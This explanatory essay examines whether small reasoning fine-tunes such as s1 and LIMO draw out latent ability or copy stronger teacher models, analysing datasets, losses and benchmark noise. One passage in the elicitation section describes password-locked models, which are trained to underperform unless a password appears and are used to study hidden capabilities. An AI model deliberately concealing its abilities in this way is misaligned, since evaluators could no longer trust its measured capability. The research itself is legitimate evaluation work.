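# Elicitation or distillation? Stronger teacher models in thousand-example reasoning fine-tunes

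## What a thousand-example reasoning fine-tune is, and two explanations of its gains

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question. It tries an approach, checks intermediate results, and sometimes starts over. In early 2025, two research groups reported that training on about a thousand traces is enough to turn an ordinary language model into a strong solver of competition mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 questions with traces in *s1*, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used about 800 in *LIMO*. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that could already follow instructions, and both concluded that the model already had most of its ability to reason before this training.

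However, both groups used traces written by stronger reasoning models. The gain could therefore reflect an ability the starting model already had but rarely used, or one it learned from the stronger models. If the starting model already had the ability, anyone with a good pretrained model and a few hundred examples can produce a strong reasoner. Otherwise, someone has to build a stronger reasoning model first to write the examples.

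### The training, token by token

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model on example answers. For reasoning, each example $i$ consists of a question $x_i$, a trace $r_i$ and a final answer $y_i$, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the trace and answer more probable given the question. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the loss as

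$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i, r_i \mid x_i).$$

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so this sum breaks up further, into one term per token. At each position, the model takes the question and the trace so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 and the weights hardly change. If the next token is "Wait" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 and the correction is much larger. Most of the training signal therefore comes from tokens the model was unlikely to write itself.

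During this training, the model learns to continue text it didn't write, and never has to solve a problem itself. The loss has no term for whether the answer is right, so the model learns a wrong solution in careful-looking prose as readily as a correct one.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on their thousand examples for five passes, making 315 updates in 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. They computed the loss only on the traces and solutions, not the questions. By their count, the set holds 4.7 million tokens, so each pass involves millions of small corrections to the model's token predictions.

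The model that writes the traces is the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and training a student on a teacher's outputs is distillation. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* treats distillation as ordinary practice, with students usually smaller than their teachers. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists the s1 and LIMO sets as distillation datasets. It names Google's Gemini as the source of s1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as one of the sources of LIMO.

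### LIMA, and the step from style to reasoning

The idea that a thousand examples might be enough came from an experiment without a teacher model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and judged them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

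The team used this to argue for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, the later training that makes it a usable assistant) teaches it which format to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

Muennighoff and colleagues compare their result to this hypothesis. In a discussion section, they hypothesize, without testing it, that pretraining had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues set out to extend LIMA's idea to reasoning and made the claim central to their paper. The two conditions of their Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis are that the model already holds the relevant knowledge and that the examples work as "cognitive templates" that show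 how to use it at length. These conditions together determine what they call the elicitation threshold, roughly the minimum amount of data needed.

But LIMA used examples written by people to train a model to please readers, while s1 and LIMO used examples written by a stronger model to train models to solve hard problems. LIMA therefore provides no evidence about the effect of using a stronger model's examples. It also used less text, roughly 750,000 tokens, which is about a sixth of what s1K (the s1 dataset) contains, though the two counts probably rest on different tokenizers.

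The original hypothesis is also rather loose. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the small-data results show alignment can be done superficially to a certain degree, and leave open how superficial it is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", and propose a measure. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The conditional complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it has access to the model:

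$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. In tests on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some tasks.

This is decent support for the general idea, but it has two limitations here. Raw pretrained models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models needed far shorter ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is post-trained, so a small dataset that works on it is weak evidence about pretraining alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measure only the final program and deliberately ignore how hard it is to find. A strong teacher may be what finds the short program, so a small dataset is compatible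 with most of the gain coming from the teacher.

### Elicitation, distillation and the view between them

Elicitation means bringing out a latent capability, one that the starting model has but does not normally show. This certainly happens in some cases. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* studies when fine-tuning can restore abilities that researchers have hidden by training a model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used similar models to compare elicitation techniques. In ordinary models, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap to a fully fine-tuned model. It is hard to see how so few parameters could store a new skill.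 Researchers know that the password-locked models have the hidden abilities because they hid them, but nobody knows whether Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has a latent ability in competition mathematics.

The distillation explanation attributes the gain to what the teacher supplies. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) claims that fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can add new reasoning primitives to a student, which later reinforcement learning can explore. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from earlier work that the teacher limits how well the student can perform.

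An explanation between these two is also possible. A student might learn a procedure from the traces (check the result, back up when stuck, keep going for longer) and apply it to mathematics it already knew. The teacher would then contribute a way of working but little mathematics. Ye and colleagues' "cognitive templates" are closer to this view than to pure activation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers some direct support. It traces sentences in distilled students' output to the teacher or to patterns already in the student, and finds plenty of both in a student trained on LIMO's revised data. In that student's correct answers, sentences from the teacher matter more in the early stages, while the student's own patterns, boosted by training, matter more in the later ones.

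Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, report a result less favourable to the elicitation explanation. They looked for directions in a base model's internal activations that trigger behaviours such as verifying or backtracking, and used the matching reasoning model only to decide when to trigger each one. This hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning, but about 11% when it had been trained by distillation. They conclude that distillation installs new mechanisms. However, their distilled models had learned from about 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 samples, so the result doesn't by itself show that a thousand examples would do the same. The low recovery could also mean that the steering method missed a behaviour the base model does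 have.

The three views lead to different expectations when an experimenter changes one ingredient and keeps the rest.

| Change | Elicitation | Distillation | A procedure applied to old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger teacher | Little difference, so long as the traces are clear | The student's score follows the teacher's | The score follows the teacher's way of working, and its knowledge matters little |
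| A weaker starting model | The gain shrinks or vanishes, whoever the teacher is | A sizeable gain remains, up to the student's capacity | Long, self-checking traces appear, with few extra correct answers |
| More examples | An early plateau | Continued gains towards the teacher's level | An early plateau, except where the student lacks the knowledge |

These are tendencies, and any column could be defended against a single bad result. The first row is also hard to interpret because stronger teachers often write differently as well. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* gives average lengths of 5,058 tokens per example for the Gemini traces in s1K and 10,038 for those that DeepSeek-R1 later wrote for the same thousand questions. If a student trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces does better, that counts against pure elicitation, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from the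 teacher's greater ability or from its longer traces.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory for the last row. A latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, so the paper proposes telling them apart by how much usable information the model absorbs as it trains. This is the sum, over all training examples, of the loss when the model first sees the example minus the finished model's loss on new examples. When training elicits an ability, the total should be small relative to the improvement, and the amount per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches an ability, the amount per example can rise for a while, because the model has to learn several pieces before any of them helps. A steep early gain may only show that the model has learned the answer format,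 which happens quickly in either case. *Bits That Count* reports the corresponding empirical result that, when an ability is elicited, a few bits in a single example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance.

### Splitting the gain

The teacher confound is the possibility that an effect credited to few, well-chosen examples is really due to the strength of the model that wrote them. A little notation makes it precise. Let $A(B)$ be the accuracy of the starting model $B$ on some test, and $A(Q,T,B)$ its accuracy after training on questions $Q$ with traces by teacher $T$. If $B$ writes its own traces, the result is $A(Q,B,B)$. The whole gain then splits in two:

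$$A(Q,T,B) - A(B) = [A(Q,B,B) - A(B)] + [A(Q,T,B) - A(Q,B,B)].$$

The first bracket is what $B$ gains from its own traces, the second what the teacher adds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $B$ scores 25%, reaches 32% after training on its own traces, and reaches 55% after training on the teacher's. Of the 30-point gain, 7 points come without a teacher and 23 with one. A paper that reports only the 25% and the 55% has measured the total gain, and any split of it fits the data. Now suppose a second teacher brings $B$ to 47%. The difference between the teachers is 8 points, and $A(Q,B,B)$ does not enter that comparison. A teacher swap (same questions and student, different teacher) therefore shows how much the choice of teacher matters, but not how much of the gain needs a stronger teacher at all.

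The first bracket is hard to measure because $A(Q,B,B)$ depends on how $B$'s own traces are selected. If $B$ trains on unfiltered samples of its own text, the expected gradient at the start is exactly zero, because the samples already follow $B$'s distribution. Any systematic gain has to come from selection, such as keeping only the correct traces or the longer ones. The choice of questions adds to the difficulty, because for most of s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed to solve. A single attempt per question by that model would therefore produce mostly incorrect traces.

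For the same reason, a positive second bracket does not prove that the teacher gave $B$ a new capability. Suppose $B$ solves a question in 2 of 100 attempts. With one attempt per question, its own traces will almost never contain the successful approach. The teacher's trace does contain it, and after training on such traces $B$ solves similar questions in 60 of 100 attempts. The second bracket includes all of that improvement, even though $B$ could already produce a correct solution occasionally.

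Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this tail reweighting and count it as elicitation. They describe post-training, so long as it stays close to the starting model, as multiplying that model's distribution $p_0(y \mid x)$ over responses by a factor that favours the desired ones:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}.$$

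$E$ is low for responses that the demonstrations favour, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the result must stay near $p_0$. A response with zero probability under $p_0$ still has zero probability after the fine-tune. Real language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu consider the set of responses a model can produce within a practical budget of samples, and call training "creation" only if it enlarges this set. A better score alone does not show whether the set grew. The natural check is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, before the fine-tune.

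A toy model from Donoway and colleagues supports the same point. A learner is choosing among $m$ possible rules, and one well-chosen example rules out all but one of them. That example removes $\log m$ bits of uncertainty, however short its label. A teacher's trace could likewise pick out which of the student's existing habits suits the problem.

The second bracket can also be negative. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports markedly better results from a model's own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's, and suggests that the stronger model's notation and level of detail were too different from the student's. However, the students had themselves been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 earlier, so their own traces were not free of a teacher's influence, which weakens the result as evidence for elicitation.

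### The tests

Three tests recur in this literature. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year and whole-number answers from 000 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%. Scores are usually pass@1, the percentage of questions answered correctly with one attempt each.

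The argument depends mostly on AIME scores, because the starting models already did well on MATH500. AIME is a very small test, with each question worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 13 points, or somewhat less when both answer the same questions. The hypothetical 23-point teacher effect above would amount to seven questions.

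Scores also depend on the evaluation procedure. Muennighoff and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 26.7% on AIME 2024, while Ye and colleagues report 16.5%. Part of the gap may arise because Muennighoff and colleagues took one deterministic answer per question, while Ye and colleagues averaged over four randomly sampled answers. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that their scores can change between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long trace can change the final answer.

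These were the usual measures in early 2025, and the scores discussed here were never at the frontier. In a later table, Muennighoff and colleagues list OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest setting, at 83.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for their best model. Frontier models have since moved far beyond that. The old scores are still useful for comparing fine-tunes if the gap is more than two or three AIME questions.

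## How s1 and LIMO were built and where stronger models entered

Stronger models wrote the traces for s1 and LIMO. They also influenced which questions the student saw, because s1 and LIMO both selected questions partly by how a reasoning model had performed on them. An experiment that varies only the choice of questions therefore leaves the teacher's influence largely in place.

### From 59,029 questions to s1K

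Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and another 11,999 came from MATH, a set of competition problems. The rest included science olympiads, AIME papers from 1983 to 2021, law and logic questions from admissions tests, and crosswords. The team added 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams, with handwritten solutions.

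They then sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its trace and solution. Every trace the student later trained on came from this step. Even for the Stanford exam questions, which had human solutions, the student trained on Gemini's attempt.

The team then removed questions with API errors, which left 54,116, and those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, which left 51,581. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tried the remaining questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with reference solutions. The team removed every question that either Qwen model had solved, which left 24,496.

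Claude also sorted the questions by subject. To fill the final set, an algorithm picked a subject at random, then picked one question from it with a strong preference for long Gemini traces. If $r$ is a question's rank within its subject, with the longest trace at $r = 1$, its chance of selection is

$$p(r) \propto 2^{-r}.$$

In a subject with many questions, the question with the longest trace has about a 50% chance of selection on each draw, and the five longest together have about 97%. The team reasoned that harder questions need more thinking tokens. The length of Gemini's trace therefore largely determined whether a question was selected.

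The algorithm chose another 384 questions differently, admitting any AIME or GPQA question that Gemini answered correctly and any MATH question that it answered correctly in more than 5,600 thinking tokens. The team later used the same three families of questions as tests. They removed questions whose wording overlapped with the test questions, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense, but it does tilt the training set towards the tests. A random thousand questions from the pool would include only about 21 from AIME and GPQA.

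Claude's role is less worrying than Gemini's because the student was not trained on any of Claude's text. Claude only graded answers and labeled each question by subject. A person with reference answers could have done the same work, though more slowly.

Many of the traces reach wrong answers. Claude 3.7, which graded the final thousand, judged only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning more than correct solutions. The share looks even lower outside the 384 special admissions. If those 384 are all correct, as the algorithm requires, only 152 of the other 616 are, or about a quarter. (The team used Claude 3.5 for the admissions, so the two graders may disagree on some.)

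This fits poorly with the simplest distillation explanation, in which a student learns to solve hard problems by training on correct solutions to them. It fits better with a version in which the student picks up useful steps and facts, since a trace can contain plenty of good mathematics and still reach a wrong answer.

### LIMO's two versions

The two LIMO datasets have different teacher models. Ye and colleagues first released a dataset of 817 examples, then published a second one of 800 examples on 30 July 2025, along with a new model and an updated paper.

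According to the first version of the LIMO paper, human experts and AI specialists wrote some of the solutions. DeepSeek-R1, the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the starting model and variants of the starting model wrote the others. Ye and colleagues made these variants by what they call self-distillation. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, studied the rest together, and chose one for each question using a mix of rules and language-model judgements.

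The first LIMO student could in principle have learned partly from people and partly from itself. The description of the pipeline doesn't give the number of final traces from each writer, so the proportions are unknown. The selection criteria seem to favor the reasoning models, though, because they reward "extremely frequent verification steps". R1 produces these constantly, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fails to check its equations in the paper's worked example.

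All of the traces in the revision come from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. The revision no longer lists human experts or the starting model as writers of the traces.

The team also used a reasoning model to select problems by difficulty. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed any that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, solved within four attempts. The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept only the 2,125 that the model solved one, two or three times.

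A success rate of 3% to 9% is very low for this model, which DeepSeek reports scores 72.6% on AIME 2024. The starting model would presumably do worse. Without the stronger models, building the same dataset from the starting model's own correct solutions might take hundreds of attempts per question, and some questions would probably yield no correct solution.

To choose among the traces, Ye and colleagues used a formula with no model in it. The score of a trace is

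$$S = 0.30\,L + 0.20\,V + 0.25\,E + 0.25\,C,$$

where $L$ measures its length, $V$ the frequency of words like "check" and "verify", $E$ the frequency of tentative words like "perhaps" and "might", and $C$ the frequency of connectives like "therefore" and "since". They adjusted the word frequencies for length, took the best-scoring trace for each question, and kept the top 800.

Because the formula only counts words, a trace that contains "let me verify" and then repeats the same mistake scores as well as one that catches it. This step also selects for the style of the reasoning models. A short, confident proof by a good mathematician would score badly, while R1's habit of thinking aloud closely fits the formula.

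### How much text a thousand examples contain

The student learns from the tokens of the traces, so a thousand questions provide more training than their number suggests. Five passes over s1K's 4.7 million tokens amount to about 23.5 million next-token predictions. Each of the 315 updates uses 16 examples and averages roughly 75,000 predictions, or slightly fewer if the 4.7 million tokens include the questions.

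For comparison, suppose the student had received only final answers in AIME format. Each answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so it carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, and a thousand answers carry at most 10,000 bits. If each token of a trace carried an average of 0.1 bits that the student couldn't already predict (an invented figure), the traces would carry 470,000 bits in total, 47 times as much.

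So the traces could hold a lot of new material, although many of those bits may come from the same few habits repeated a thousand times. Even so, the small number of examples is a weak argument that the teacher can't have taught much.

LIMO's revised recipe repeats its training data more. Ye and colleagues trained the student for 15 passes over the 800 traces, with 64 examples per update, which took about 190 updates.

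Muennighoff and colleagues also tested how much the later parts of the traces matter. When they limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut 74% of them short, the student scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% when trained on complete examples. The student trained on cut traces also thought for much longer, using 20,721 tokens per question compared with 6,984. They attribute this to the missing endings, which left the student with less practice at moving from thinking to answering. On MATH500 the two students were only one point apart. Long thinking by itself evidently did little for the first student's AIME score, which was one question above the starting model's 26.7%.

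### Scores, and the case for elicitation

These are the main results as each group measured them. Budget forcing controls the length of the model's thinking by cutting it off or by adding "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, measured by Muennighoff and colleagues | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
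| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Starting model, measured by Ye and colleagues | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| LIMO, revision | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |

The gains are large, but comparing them between the two papers is risky. LIMO's first version gained 40.6 points on AIME and s1 gained 23.3 before budget forcing, but about ten points of that difference arise because LIMO reports a lower score for the same starting model.

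The first LIMO paper averaged over sixteen answers per AIME question and the revision over four, but both report the same baseline scores, including the 16.5. An average over four answers to 30 questions moves in steps of 0.83 points, so it can be 15.8 or 16.7 but not 16.5. With sixteen answers, 79 correct out of 480 gives 16.5. Ye and colleagues therefore seem to have kept the old baselines, which would mean that the 16.5 and the 63.3 come from different procedures. The rise from 57.1 to 63.3 between versions is also hard to interpret, because it amounts to about two questions and the training questions, teachers and selection rule all changed at once.

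Muennighoff and colleagues offer little support for interpreting these scores as elicitation beyond their hypothesis about pretraining. Elsewhere in the same paper they emphasize distillation instead, and the scores are consistent with both descriptions. They measured Gemini at 60.0% on AIME 2024 by typing all 30 questions into its web interface, noted that s1 nearly matches it, and concluded that "our distillation procedure was likely effective".

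In the s1 paper, the starting model answered each question 64 times, and a majority vote over those answers still scored below s1. But a majority vote can miss latent ability. If a model finds the right answer in 5 of 64 attempts and a particular wrong answer in 20, the vote goes to the wrong answer, even though the model can solve the problem. Pass@64 on the same samples would have been more informative, because it counts a question as solved if any of the 64 answers is correct.

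Ye and colleagues argue at more length that the ability is already latent in the model. They cite the growth of mathematical text in pretraining. By their figures, Llama 2 learned from 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. They add that long traces give a model room to use what it knows, which they call a "cognitive workspace". Both points make latent ability plausible, but they would be just as true if the teacher had supplied most of the gain.

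LIMO's best evidence for elicitation is that its gains spread beyond its training data, which is all mathematics and includes no Chinese problems. The first version's score rose from 48.0% to 66.7% on GPQA's science questions and from 27.3% to 75.4% on a Chinese high-school competition. Eight hundred mathematics traces can't have taught the student much biology, so the knowledge must have been there already, and training helped the student use it.

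The size of the GPQA gain is less certain. *OpenThinker-32B*, the model card of another fine-tune of the same starting model, reports its own evaluation of LIMO at 58.1% on GPQA Diamond. That would be a gain of about ten points, not nineteen, over the 48% or 49% that the two groups measured for the starting model. With 198 questions, ten points is still probably a real improvement. It supports the view that fine-tuning elicited knowledge the model already had, but the way of working that brought out this knowledge could still have come from the teachers.

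The LIMO paper also compares the models' written solutions. LIMO questions its own statements and rechecks its calculations, much as DeepSeek-R1 does, while the starting model doesn't. Ye and colleagues count this as strong support for their hypothesis. But we would also expect distillation to make a student behave like its teacher, so this comparison can't distinguish elicitation from distillation.

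Ye and colleagues' main table omits the reasoning models that wrote LIMO's traces. It includes OpenAI's o1-preview, at 44.6% on AIME 2024, and QwQ-32B-Preview, at 50.0%, both below LIMO. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at 79.8% and its distilled 32-billion-parameter version at 72.6%, both well above LIMO. A reader who saw only the LIMO table might conclude that a small dataset had beaten the leading reasoning models, when LIMO still scored below two of the models that wrote its traces.

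### Experiments that keep the teacher fixed

Both groups ran further experiments to test which features of their data mattered. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other selections from their pool. They computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K with a paired bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the test questions with replacement and comparing both models on each sample.

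| Training set | AIME 2024 | Interval for the difference from s1K, in points |
|---|---|---|
| s1K | 50.0 | – |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | −27 to −3 |
| 1,000 for diversity only | 26.7 | −40 to −10 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13.3 to +20.0 |

A fourth alternative, the thousand longest traces, also did worse on AIME, with an interval from −36.7 to 0. The intervals are wide because the test has 30 questions. They reflect variation from the choice of test questions, but not from the training run or the random selection of a thousand examples.

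Still, the selection seems to matter. After training on a random thousand examples, the student solved four fewer AIME questions than it did with the selected thousand. A thousand Gemini traces chosen only for diversity left its AIME score unchanged at 26.7%, although its MATH500 score rose from 84.0% to 91.2%. The unchanged AIME score suggests that a strong teacher is not sufficient.

None of this measures what Gemini contributed, because Gemini wrote the traces in every one of these sets. In the earlier notation, with $Q$ for the questions, $T$ for the teacher and $B$ for the starting model, the experiments compare

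$$A(Q_1,T,B) - A(Q_2,T,B).$$

Gemini is the teacher on both sides of the comparison, so good questions could produce better results than bad ones whether Gemini was responsible for nearly all of the gain or none of it. The selection rule also depends on Gemini, since s1K favours questions on which Gemini wrote a lot or was right. Some of the benefit attributed to "careful selection" may therefore come from the teacher.

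The result for all 59,000 examples looks like better evidence for elicitation. Training on almost sixty times as many examples, for 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, raised the AIME score by one question, which looks like the early plateau that elicitation predicts. But Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%, only three questions more than a student at 50.0%. If students tend to stop near their teacher's level, the larger dataset had almost no room to show an advantage. Such a small advantage would also be hard to detect on a 30-question test.

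In the first version of LIMO, Ye and colleagues directly tested how the quality of the traces affected the student. They took 500 LIMO questions, collected solutions by people and by models, and sorted these into five levels by how well organised, explained and self-checked they were. They then trained the student on each level separately. It scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 and 12 points higher on MATH500 when trained on the best level than on the worst.

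This comparison is much cleaner than most because the questions and the student model stayed the same. Ye and colleagues say that they sorted solutions strictly by quality and ignored their source, but the trained students' answers suggest that the source changed along with the quality. Students trained on the two lowest levels wrote answers of 230 and 445 tokens on average, while those trained on the upper three averaged between about 4,700 and 5,300. The lower students' most frequent words include "since", "thus" and "let", while "wait" and "perhaps" appear only from the third level up. The lower levels very likely hold ordinary short solutions, and the upper levels hold traces from reasoning models.

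If so, this experiment came close to testing the teacher's contribution, but Ye and colleagues didn't report who wrote the solutions at each level. Readers could have separated the effect of the writer from that of trace quality if the paper had included this information or compared good and bad traces by the same writer. As it stands, the 15 points could come from better explanations, longer working, or a stronger writer.

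To test the effect of question difficulty, Ye and colleagues had the same model, DeepSeek-R1, answer three sets of 500 questions: easy ones from MATH, harder ones from MATH, and past AIME problems. The student trained on past AIME problems reached 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16-point improvement that they credit to the choice of problems alone. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the contest, though the same student also had the best MATH500 score, 91.2%.

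If the 16 points are the distance from the easy set, the student trained on that set scored about 35%, roughly twice the starting model's 16.5%. The easy set came from the two lowest difficulty levels of MATH, and a model that gets about 80% on MATH500 can surely solve most of those problems already. R1's traces on them therefore contain hardly any mathematics that the student lacked, but they do show how R1 goes about a problem. The student's gain is decent evidence for the intermediate view.

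In the revision, Ye and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 400 to 2,000 to find how few are enough. The earlier difficulty test suggests that a few hundred can achieve most of the full set's score, since 500 past AIME problems with R1 traces gave 51.5% and the full 817 examples gave 57.1%. The same two limitations apply as in s1. Strong reasoning models wrote the traces at every size, so the results don't show how many examples a student would need if a weaker model wrote them. And with only 2,125 problems in the pool, a set of 2,000 has to include nearly all of the traces that the scoring formula ranked low, so average quality falls as the number of examples rises.

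(The first version has one more experiment, in which an older Qwen model gained far less from the same LIMO data. That one varies the student, so it bears on the other half of the hypothesis.)

### NuminaMath, OpenThoughts and the claim that less is more

LIMO became famous for its comparison with NuminaMath-100k, a random sample of 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, which is a public set of mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on each dataset. The model trained on NuminaMath-100k scored 6.5% on AIME 2024, while LIMO's first version scored 57.1% with 817 examples. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to "uncurated reasoning chains" and conclude that selection and quality matter more than quantity.

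This comparison can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The datasets differ in size by a factor of about 120, but they also differ in the difficulty of the questions, the length of the solutions and, most importantly, who wrote the solutions. NuminaMath's are conventional worked answers, while LIMO's are mostly or entirely long traces from reasoning models.

The 6.5% is also well below the 16.5% that the starting model scored before this training, and on MATH500 the student fell from 79.4% to 59.2%. So training on NuminaMath made the student worse, and the 50.6-point difference includes that decline as well as LIMO's gain. This is probably because the student learned to write short answers and lost the more careful habits its developers had trained into it, though Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

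The table also has a fairer comparison. The same starting model scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 after training on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, coding and puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 generated the solutions in that set and some of those in the first version of LIMO, so the gap in teacher strength is much smaller here, though not zero.

With this third score, the contrast splits into two steps:

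$$57.1 - 6.5 = (50.2 - 6.5) + (57.1 - 50.2) = 43.7 + 6.9.$$

The larger gain, 43.7 points, is between two big datasets, one with conventional solutions and one with solutions written by R1. Going from 114,000 R1 examples to LIMO's 817 adds only 6.9 points, or about two questions. About 86% of the total difference is therefore between the two big datasets, so having few examples can't explain most of it. Those datasets also differ in their questions, so the 43.7 points can't all be attributed to R1.

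Even the remaining 6.9 points are in doubt. Bespoke Labs' announcement, *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, reports very different results. The OpenThoughts team trained the same starting model on its own, larger dataset, OpenThoughts-114k, and the resulting model scores 66.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for LIMO, a difference of about three questions. Unlike LIMO, the announcement concludes that scaling up data is a way to train strong reasoners.

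Each group has an interest in its own dataset, and AIME scores are noisy. A later model card, *OpenThinker2-32B*, lists the same model at 68.0%. But the disagreement extends to larger tests. Ye and colleagues' OpenThoughts student scored 42.9% on GPQA, below the starting model, even though its training data included science. The OpenThinker team reports 61.6% for its own model on GPQA Diamond. A gap of nearly 19 points on a 198-question test is too large to be chance. Differences in scoring could account for some of it, but it seems more likely that the OpenThoughts training run in the LIMO paper went badly. If it did, LIMO's advantage over a large dataset from a similar teacher may not exist.

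The small datasets are still impressive. In the *OpenThinker-32B* table, the model trained on 114,000 examples scores 66.0%, and LIMO reaches 56.7% with less than 1% as many. The original s1, with Gemini's traces, scores 36.0%, but s1.1, which uses the same thousand questions with new traces by DeepSeek-R1, reaches 64.7%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with 800,000 examples, reaches 76.7%. On these figures, a thousand R1 traces get a student most of the way to that score, and hundreds of thousands more still add something.

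## The same thousand questions answered by two teachers

About a week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues ran a teacher swap. They gave the same 1,000 questions to DeepSeek-R1, collected its traces, and trained the same starting model on them with the same procedure. They called the new dataset s1K-1.1 and the new student s1.1. These are the scores without budget forcing:

| Test | Questions | s1 (Gemini's traces) | s1.1 (R1's traces) | Extra questions solved |
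|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 7 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 56.6 | 60.6 | 8 |

The student trained on R1's traces did better on all four tests, but only the AIME 2025 difference is large. AIME 2025 is also a more trustworthy test than AIME 2024. It took place in February 2025, after Alibaba released the starting model, so the model can't have seen the questions in pretraining. It could have seen the AIME 2024 questions, and if both students had memorized some of those answers, the difference in their scores on that test would understate the difference in their abilities.

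Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and say it gave worse results than R1, but they give no scores, so we can't tell whether it did better or worse than Gemini. Still, their remark suggests that strong models are not all equally good teachers.

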